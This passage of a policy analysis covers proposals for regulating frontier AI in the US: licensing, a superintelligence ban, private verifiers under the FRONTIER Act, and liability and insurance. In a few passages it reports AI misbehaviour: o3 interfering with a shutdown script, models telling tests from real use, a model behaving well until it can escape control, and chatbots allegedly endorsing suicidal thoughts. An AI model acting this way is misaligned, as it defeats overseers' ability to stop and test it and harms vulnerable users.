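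A license to train would address dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model's weights. The regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it would have to judge how well the company protects its weights, how it will monitor the model during training, and what it will do if a dangerous ability appears. The regulator could also license training in stages, letting the company continue only after tests on the partly trained model. Enforcement would probably start with the computing power. An earlier bill in the U.S. Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing.

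Licensing was briefly popular. In May 2023, Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate, and that September Hawley and Blumenthal proposed one. Two years later, Altman told another Senate hearing that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous", and the senators introduced their testing bill rather than a licensing bill.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, responded to the paper in 2023 with *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that limits on who may develop models would concentrate power in the few companies that had permission, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that licensing would become unenforceable as training got cheaper. The compute needed for any given capability is falling, which supports their argument on a timescale of years.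 But in the short run only a few companies can train the most capable models, and even a few months' warning is useful.

Some of the paper's co-authors have since worked on less drastic measures. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommended that regulators start with broad principles and close supervision, then write specific rules as they learned more. Miles Brundage founded the auditing institute AVERI, and Jade Leung works at the British testing institute.

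### The Sanders–Casar ban

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new regulator, which MeriTalk reports would be a cabinet-level agency, had rules and a process for reviewing models. For everything short of superintelligence, the pause would therefore lead to something like an approval system.

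The bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, which its sponsors regard as warning signs. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* gives the ability to subvert shutdown commands as one example and reports penalties on par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

The sponsors' strongest argument is that approval works only if somebody can show that a superintelligent system is safe. If nobody knows how to control such a system, a developer has already taken the risk by building one to test. A ban would stop the developer from building it.

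But the bill's definitions are broad enough to cover systems that already exist. OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president said it might count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A model that matches people at most mental work would fit the first half of the sponsors' definition. An earlier model showed the shutdown trait. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs after being told to let itself be shut down. The magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI, and it seems to be right on this point.

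A criminal law must also make clear in advance what it forbids, which is difficult when a developer may discover a banned ability only after training. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Prosecutors could at least define that as something a company does, but AI already does a growing share of the leading developers' research, so the bill would have to set a limit on how much is allowed.

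### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants

Supporters of requiring approval for AI models point out that nobody can sell a new drug, fly passengers in a new type of airliner or run a nuclear reactor without the government's permission.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, or six for a priority drug. The trials beforehand usually take most of a decade. The FDA's most famous success was keeping thalidomide off the US market in the early 1960s. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, very few of them American. At the time, the FDA could block a drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days if the agency didn't object. The block worked because the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was stubborn and kept finding the application incomplete. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require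 FDA approval and make companies prove that their drugs work.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than one person. Certification is part of the reason, along with pilot training, air traffic control and thorough accident investigations. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and 346 people died in two crashes. The agency then used an emergency order to ground the plane for 20 months. It needed that emergency power even though it had an approval process, which is a reason for Congress to pass something like section 8 whatever else it does.

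Getting a permit can be slow and expensive, as it is for nuclear reactors. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing an application to certify its design and waited about six years for the final decision. American reactors have an excellent safety record, but coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Whenever regulation made a reactor too expensive and coal was used instead, more people probably died. People blame regulators for accidents but rarely for keeping useful things from being built, so an AI regulator would also have an incentive to be too cautious. If better models speed up medical research, delaying them will also lead to more deaths.

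All three regulators also started with a fairly good idea of how their products fail. An airliner's wing must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and hold it for at least three seconds. Engineers can calculate that load and bend a real wing to check. Nobody can yet write a rule like that for a model's tendency to deceive.

### What would a clinical trial of a model measure?

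The closest equivalent is an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the core tasks, so the models gave no measurable advantage overall. However, the people with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

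A regulator could require a randomized trial like this one. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and developers had released better ones by the time the results appeared in early 2026. A drug, by contrast, stays the same during its trial and for decades afterward. An approval system that relied on uplift studies would either delay each model's release until its study was finished or approve the model on evidence about an older one.

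Rare failures are harder to measure. If a model fails with probability *p* in each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. So a regulator that wants to be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one session in a million needs about three million tests without a failure. If people use the model ten million times a day, it could still fail about ten times a day. Drug trials have the same limitation. If none of 3,000 patients gets a given side effect, the trial shows only that fewer than about one in 1,000 people will get it. The FDA relies on monitoring to catch rarer side effects, which works because it can act after only some patients have been harmed, but a single catastrophic failure of a model might not leave a regulator time to act.

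The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that models could already often distinguish tests from real use. Regulators faced a similar problem with Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and reduce their emissions only while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. University researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them.

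A regulator could also look at records of the model's real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognize. These records would help, but they can't show how a model would behave in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Tests are better at revealing dangerous abilities than at ruling them out, so it makes more sense to require extra precautions when a model shows a dangerous ability than to allow its release because it passed.

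### Delay, incumbents and China

Review doesn't have to take years. The government finished its extra testing of GPT-5.6 thirteen days after the limited preview began. Congress could set a deadline, but it would also have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Letting the model go on sale, as OpenAI proposes, means that an overworked agency approves everything by default, while making the model wait lets the agency block a product by doing nothing. One compromise is to require approval only for models that reach a published danger threshold, so that a small staff can concentrate on a few cases a year. Those models should have to wait even if the regulator misses the deadline, but the company should be able to appeal quickly to a judge.

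Approval also tends to protect companies that are already large, because they can spread the cost over more sales. The FDA charges more than $4 million just to review a new drug application with clinical data. High thresholds mostly solve this problem. Howard's warning about power is harder to answer. If developers need permission to release a model but not to use it themselves, each delay extends the time when only they have its abilities. Any approval rule should therefore also cover internal use, as section 8 does.

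House Speaker Mike Johnson says Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. The strongest version of their concern is that a 90-day approval process would use up three of the four to seven months by which closed models lead the best downloadable ones, many of them Chinese, in hacking. However, approval would delay only the release, not the next training run, and defenders could have the model early, as they did with Mythos. Beijing also requires many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register before launch, and it had registered about 300 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Those checks mostly concern political content, so they provide little evidence of how burdensome testing for weapons capabilities would be, but they do show that developers can stay close to the frontier while needing permission to launch.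 A license to train would damage the American lead more, and is hard to justify without some agreement with China.

### The First Amendment

Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks, which are a form of prior restraint. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that publishing weights is speech too, and that an approval requirement is therefore a prior restraint.

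If judges agreed, the burden of proof would become a constitutional question. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for licensing films. It held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and that a court must be able to rule promptly. An approval law modeled on drug regulation would fail the first condition because it puts the burden on the company. Section 8 puts the burden on the government, but a company might have to wait 45 days before asking a judge to review the evidence.

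The government's best reply is that it would be regulating what a model can do, not what it expresses. People don't learn a developer's opinions by reading the trillion numbers that make up a model, and a model that breaks into a power grid isn't expressing an opinion. Courts usually allow rules that limit speech only incidentally, if the rules serve an important purpose and don't restrict much more speech than necessary. In 1979, a federal judge restricted even ordinary speech, temporarily stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after others published similar information.

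No court seems to have decided whether a model's weights are speech. A narrow order against one dangerous model would be much easier to defend than a rule that every model needs approval, especially if it covered what a chatbot may say about politics or history. Open-weight developers would have the strongest free-speech claim, because they publish weights that others can study and change.

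## Can private auditors stand in for a regulator?

If every frontier model needed a permit, officials would have to judge each one, and CAISI has about $15 million a year for testing them. As a middle course, the government could decide how safe a company has to be and license private organizations to check whether it is. The companies would pay for the checks, and the private organizations could offer salaries that a federal agency can't.

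Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a general version of this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). (Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would cover.) AI companies would hire private regulators licensed by the government. The government would set the outcomes, such as a minimum level of consumer access to credit in banking, and revoke the licenses of private regulators that didn't achieve them. Private regulators would choose their own methods, such as benchmarks or red-teaming, and compete for clients, but not on how well they protect the public.

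Competition should then produce cheaper ways of reaching the same level of safety, but only if officials can measure that level. If they can't, private regulators can most easily win clients by asking less of them. Hadfield and Clark recognize this problem in the later version of their proposal, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which requires governments to develop the expertise to evaluate what private regulators achieve and to credibly threaten to revoke their licenses.

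Unlike loans, AI catastrophes are too rare for officials to judge a private regulator by counting them. Suppose the clients of a careful regulator have a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a careless one have a 2% chance. Over five years, the careful regulator has a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one has a 90% chance. Although the annual risk differs tenfold, officials would learn very little from a clean record. They would have to examine how each regulator does its work.

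### Two jobs that both get called auditing

An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. The auditor can do the first mostly through records and interviews, but the second requires an opinion on questions that experts still dispute.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model's knowledge of biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model gets 95% of the answers right. The staff run the test, the model scores 94%, and the company releases it without safeguards. An auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong, but one judging the framework itself would ask why the threshold was 95%.

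The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance check. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its published framework and the state's transparency rules. This is still useful, because voluntary promises are hard to verify without a right to inspect. More than two years after the 2023 White House commitments, outsiders had no such right and so couldn't tell whether many of the companies had kept their promises.

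But a compliance audit is only as strict as the framework it checks against, and the company writes that framework. If the company promises only to monitor its models "appropriately", the auditor has almost nothing to check.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of audit. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. They took it from their Great American AI Act draft, which already included private verifiers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The bill came seven weeks after the draft, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. In September, Trahan, Obernolte and eight colleagues asked House leaders to advance AI legislation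 urgently, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

The July bill would create a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, to write the detailed rules and receive companies' reports. Every frontier developer would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and publish transparency reports. Large developers would also have to have a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements and have an auditor check their compliance every year, and very large ones would need an independent verification organization (IVO) as well. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders, and the federal rules would override state rules on the same subjects.

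Most violations could cost a company up to $1 million a day. A developer that ignored a duty for a month could owe $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation of one of the state laws. State attorneys general could choose to receive the companies' reports and could bring their own lawsuits over violations.

The table compares the Illinois audit with the two in the July bill.

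| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework and the transparency rules? | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the developer's precautions good enough? |
| Who needs one | Large developers | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Every year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |

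The bill has clear independence rules for compliance auditors. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. For IVOs, the bill leaves the equivalent rules to the under secretary.

### How an IVO would work

To become an IVO, an organization would submit a plan to the under secretary. The plan would describe the organization's tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date and recommend fixes, and its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could grant a license only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the organization independent of the AI industry.

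The developer would then choose an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, but the IVO would have to describe in its report any serious limits on its access. METR had to accept redactions to its assessment of Anthropic to see the company's data. An IVO would have a legal right to the data, and officials could read its full report, although the developer could still redact the public version.

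The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no official chance to soften it first. Suppose an IVO reports on June 1, 2028 that a developer's monitoring of its own AI agents is inadequate. The developer has until June 15 to say what it will do about the problem. If it replies on the last day, the IVO has until June 22 to say whether that is enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the original report by July 1.

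Thirty days is a long time in this industry; Astra went from first warning to release in 27. The bill therefore requires a supplemental report within seven days if the IVO decides that new information or a new capability has made its earlier conclusions wrong. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The arrangement is weak when the developer disagrees with the IVO. In the June example, the developer could reply that it will improve its monitoring by the end of the year. The IVO could call this inadequate, and the developer would have to send that opinion to the under secretary. But the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has no penalty for rejecting an IVO's advice. It requires the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, without giving examples. Unless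 those rules were strict or the danger was imminent, the developer could continue as planned.

An independent verification organization (IVO) would lose its license if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence, or if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, it could keep its license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This exception is fair to careful IVOs, but it also gives every IVO a reason to report even minor concerns, which could make serious warnings harder for officials to find.

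An IVO would have little to lose except its license. The bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone has died or suffered serious physical injury because of the IVO's willful misconduct, and the plaintiff must prove this by "clear and convincing evidence". If a cyberattack destroyed a $2 billion factory without hurting anyone, the owner couldn't sue the IVO even if the IVO had lied in its report. Without some protection, a small nonprofit probably couldn't get insurance and might refuse the work, but it is hard to justify protecting an IVO that lies.

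### What counts as acceptable?

IVOs would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough precaution that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

Suppose a model brings $50 billion a year in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, counting the deaths as well as the damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. Now suppose a new safeguard would cost $1 billion a year and halve the risk. It would save $5 billion a year on average, so a sensible regulator would want it. But the model passes without it, so on a plain reading the developer doesn't need to add it.

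The bill's standard allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the model's benefits were $1.1 trillion a year, it would pass with a 10% annual chance of the same catastrophe. A better standard would require every precaution that prevents more expected harm than it costs, and would also require the benefits to outweigh the remaining risk.

The bill also doesn't specify which alternative to measure the benefits against. If customers could switch to a rival's model that was almost as good, taking this one off the market might cost them $2 billion a year instead of $50 billion. At $2 billion, the model in the first example would fail.

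Drug regulation is a good precedent for weighing benefits against risks, and a standard of zero risk would ban every frontier model. But patients who take a drug receive most of its benefits and bear most of its risks, while the victims of an engineered pandemic may never have used the model. The risk is also much harder to estimate. One careful expert might put the annual chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 100, and another at one in 100,000. The expected annual loss is $100 billion on the first estimate and $100 million on the second, so whether the model passes could depend on which expert the IVO employs. An IVO that wants to keep its client will be tempted to choose the expert with the lower estimate.

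### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors give in to that temptation comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants used to choose and pay their own auditors.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants, assigned each an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians went back to a random sample of the plants and measured the same smokestacks and drains. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

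Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people.

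The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. Honest reports gave them good reason to, because the regulator could act on the reports by shutting plants down, and it tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't be sure how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements. Gujarat's auditors were also measuring smoke, and a technician with the right instrument can show that a smoke reading is false. An audit of an AI model's safety is harder to check because honest experts can disagree about whether the model is safe.

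### Rating agencies and Boeing

Credit rating agencies are a closer match for IVOs in this respect, because they also give opinions about unlikely disasters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into bonds and paid an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's gave its top rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of them.

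The rating agencies' models also relied on recent history, in which house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country, so even an agency with no conflict of interest might have made the same mistake. Regulators made the damage worse by letting banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, which meant one bad judgment could weaken many banks at once. Similarly, if five AI developers used the same IVO, a problem it missed could leave the same gap in all their safeguards.

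Congress considered a solution like Gujarat's for credit ratings. In May 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Al Franken's proposal to have a board assign rating agencies to new bonds. The final law replaced the proposal with a study and left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up such a system. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

The FAA authorized Boeing's own employees to do much of the checking on the 737 MAX. In its 2020 report on the plane's two crashes, the House Transportation Committee found that this arrangement had left the FAA poorly informed. During development, Boeing gave MCAS, its flight-control software, much more power to push the plane's nose down, and some FAA officials making important decisions didn't know. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorized employees who responded said they had perceived undue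 pressure.

Yet the FAA had good reasons to delegate. It had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. In 2019, its acting head told the Senate that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. An AI regulator would have the same problem on a smaller scale. The FAA's mistake was to delegate so much that it no longer understood a critical part of the plane.

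### If the developer picks the IVO

The July version of the FRONTIER Act avoids Boeing's problem, since an IVO would be a separate organization with its own license. But the developer would choose and pay the IVO, as the factories did in Gujarat and the banks did before 2008. An IVO might have only two or three clients, so losing one could cost it half or a third of its income. The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, which would provide most of their revenue.

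Trahan has since revised this part of the bill. On November 19, her office released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. In the updated version, the government would assign the evaluators, and officials could order a developer to correct problems.

If the government assigns evaluators, a developer can't choose a lenient one, and an evaluator doesn't need to please the developer to be hired again. An order to correct would prevent the developer in the June example from leaving its monitoring as it was until the end of the year.

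Assignment alone may not be enough, since Gujarat also had central payment and repeat measurements. Congress could centralize payment by charging developers a fee and paying evaluators from a common fund. For repeat measurements, the July text already let the under secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and a second IVO could apparently do it. If five developers each had two reports a year, repeating a random fifth of them would mean only two repeats a year. A repeat could show whether the first IVO had run the tests it described and whether the results could be reproduced, though it wouldn't establish whether the model was safe.

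Government staff would still have to read both reports and decide which to believe. A private system needs a smaller public agency than an approval system, but the agency's staff have to be just as skilled. If CAISI had no one who could tell a good evaluation from a bad one, officials would be trusting IVOs the way bank regulators trusted the rating agencies.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

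Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. At the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per technical employee, a team of 30 would cost $10.5 million a year, about 0.3% of the average yearly spending of a developer that barely qualifies as very large. Teams of that size for five such developers would require 150 people.

Finding 150 people who understand frontier models and are independent of the companies would be much harder. Most people who have trained or tested such a model did so at a frontier developer, and many still own shares in one or hope to work at one again. If the independence rules excluded all of them, IVOs would have trouble finding staff, but if the rules were lax, IVOs would be filled with people who have close ties to the developers. A reasonable compromise would be to make evaluators sell their shares and wait a year or two before taking a job at a company they have assessed.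 Six companies have also promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and those auditors will be recruiting from the same group.

Supporters reply that the market will grow once the law creates demand, as happened with financial auditing, and that a private IVO can hire people a federal agency can't afford. They also think private verifiers would adapt faster than a regulator. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, points out that the bill doesn't freeze "a single testing method into statute" and lets competing verifiers improve their methods. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

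Adaptability is a strong argument for using private verifiers, though a weaker one than their ability to pay more. Anthropic's models outgrew most of its quick biology tests, and any test Congress wrote into law would go out of date in the same way. An IVO could replace a test the next day if its license allowed. But the government could get much of this flexibility by letting its own testers choose their methods, as CAISI's already do.

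A shortage of verifiers would also make the threat of losing a license less credible. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit most big American companies. Three years later, KPMG admitted to helping clients evade billions of dollars in taxes, and prosecutors let it pay $456 million instead of putting it on trial, partly because they worried about losing another firm. If only two IVOs had the skill to assess a frontier developer, an under secretary would hesitate to close one of them.

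The July bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are. Those reports could matter because a very large developer would have no duty to hire an IVO until the under secretary had licensed one with room for new clients. The bill doesn't specify who would assess the developers if no organization qualified.

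## Can lawsuits, insurance and consumer law make developers careful?

American law already makes companies pay for many of the harms they cause, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Liability therefore works as a form of regulation, though it applies after the harm is done. It needs no new agency, because the victims and their lawyers do the investigating. They can also get a judge to make the company hand over internal documents, which CAISI can't do.

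Most of the argument concerns these rules:

- Under negligence, a company pays for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care.
- Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful.
- Under product liability, a maker or seller pays when a defect in its product, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, injures someone.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that frontier AI should be treated much like dynamite and pet tigers, his examples of strict liability.

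Suppose a chatbot's bad advice injures 100 people a year, with losses averaging $1 million each, and a safeguard costing $30 million a year would prevent half of the injuries. If strict liability made the company pay for every injury, spending $30 million would save it $50 million, so it would add the safeguard without anyone ordering it to. Negligence law gives it a similar reason, because under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. But negligence, unlike strict liability, requires victims to identify the missing precaution and prove that it was worth taking, which is hard when the company knows far more about the model than they do.

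### A company can't pay more than it has

If a company worth $50 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion. But victims could recover at most $50 billion, so the company can expect to pay at most 1% of that, or $500 million. Other people bear the remaining $9.5 billion of expected harm.

Now suppose the company can buy a series of precautions at $100 million each, and each one halves the remaining risk.

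| Precaution | Chance of disaster | Expected harm prevented | Expected payment saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% to 0.5% | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Second | 0.5% to 0.25% | $2.5 billion | $125 million |
| Third | 0.25% to 0.125% | $1.25 billion | $63 million |
| Fourth | 0.125% to 0.063% | $625 million | $31 million |
| Fifth | 0.063% to 0.031% | $313 million | $16 million |
| Sixth | 0.031% to 0.016% | $156 million | $8 million |

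All six precautions are worth their cost to society. The company buys only the first two, because the third would cost it $100 million and save it $63 million. It skips the other four, which would cost $400 million in total, and this leaves the chance of disaster 16 times as high as it would be with all six.

The leading developers are worth much more than $50 billion. Texas values OpenAI at over $1.4 trillion in its lawsuit against the company (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). OpenAI could pay for the whole disaster on paper, but much of its value is investors' hope of future profits, which would probably disappear soon after the disaster. The harm could also be far greater than $1 trillion. The International Monetary Fund put the output lost to Covid-19 at almost $14 trillion.

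### Insurance, near misses and nuclear plants

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and requiring them to insure against that liability. If the company in the example had to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion. The first precaution would halve that premium, and the company would then want to take all six precautions.

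No insurer could sell that policy. The whole US property and casualty insurance industry has a financial cushion of roughly $1 trillion, which must also cover hurricanes and car crashes. A requirement of $10 billion might be more realistic. It would raise the money available to victims from 5% of the harm to 6% for a company worth $50 billion, but about fiftyfold for a start-up worth $200 million. Compulsory insurance would therefore make the most difference for small developers, which compute and revenue thresholds tend to miss. Weil's framework, as Harvard College (2026) summarized it for a talk, would require more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increased.

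Insurers might also act a bit like regulators. Trout expects them to model the risks, monitor developers, advise on preventing losses and even lobby for stricter rules. Like the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, they would lack good data on AI catastrophes, but an insurer at least loses its own money if it is too lenient. Insurers seem to be getting more cautious. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but that insurers are adding exclusions as losses mount. The paper treats catastrophic risks as a separate problem.

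#### The Price-Anderson system

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Private companies wouldn't build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers wouldn't cover the worst case. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the other large reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. This adds up to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has to decide whether to pay the rest.

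The shared layer gives each operator a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. Frontier developers currently have no such reason. If five developers each had to contribute up to $20 billion after an accident at any one of them, the fund could reach $100 billion, and a careful developer would have a strong interest in exposing a careless one.

Price-Anderson's cap on liability is harder to defend. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out, capping liability does not limit the actual harm. Japan's government estimates that the Fukushima accident cost more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, which would have exhausted the American fund several times over. Operators of American reactors also need a license and face constant federal inspection, so Congress has never relied on Price-Anderson alone to keep them careful. Trout likewise says that liability and insurance are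 no substitute for regulation.

#### Paying for the disaster that didn't happen

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that if courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe, they should collect them earlier, when a smaller accident shows that the developer was risking a catastrophe. Courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the victim's losses.

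Suppose a developer's practices create a 1% chance each year of a $10 million accident, and a 0.01% chance of a related $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million a year. The smaller accident happens once a century on average, so a court would have to award $10 billion in punitive damages each time to make the developer bear that cost. A $50 billion company could pay that much, so the prospect of such an award would give it a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

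A punitive award this large may be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's losses would be lawful. In this example the ratio is 1,000 to one. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Even if courts accepted the idea, developers might respond by eliminating the small accidents and leaving the large risk alone. Weil acknowledges this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and would tie punitive damages closely to how much preventing the small harm also reduces the large risk. A more capable model might also behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, as Weil notes in an article for Noema, and courts would then have no near miss to punish.

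### Is a chatbot a product?

People harmed by chatbots can already sue without these reforms. OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In February 2026, a California judge grouped twelve of them for coordinated proceedings. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing, according to the National Law Review.

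If a chatbot counts as a product, plaintiffs can win by showing that its design was defective, without proving that the company was careless. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such a claim proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that the judge treated the app as a product for alleged defects in its design, but not in the ideas or expressions the chatbot produced. The judge also rejected a blanket argument that the app was not a product because it was software, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026).

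That ruling only allowed the case to continue, and by January 2026 the parties were close to settling. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, still expects litigation over chatbots to go on for a long time. No appeals court seems to have decided the question. In three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI is arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that the company isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google has made a similar argument about chatbot outputs.

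The shooting cases matter for catastrophic risk because many of the disasters that frontier laws address also involve a criminal using a model. If judges decide that the criminal's choice relieves the developer of responsibility, developers will have little to fear from lawsuits over misuse.

Plaintiffs also have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, say that ChatGPT coached him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years. The parties have his chat history but still disagree about the cause.

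### The states and the FTC

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for a victim to come forward. Florida was the first to do so, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI, and Altman personally, of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety. It also includes claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance, and cites Altman's warnings about human extinction as evidence that the product's dangers outweigh its benefits.

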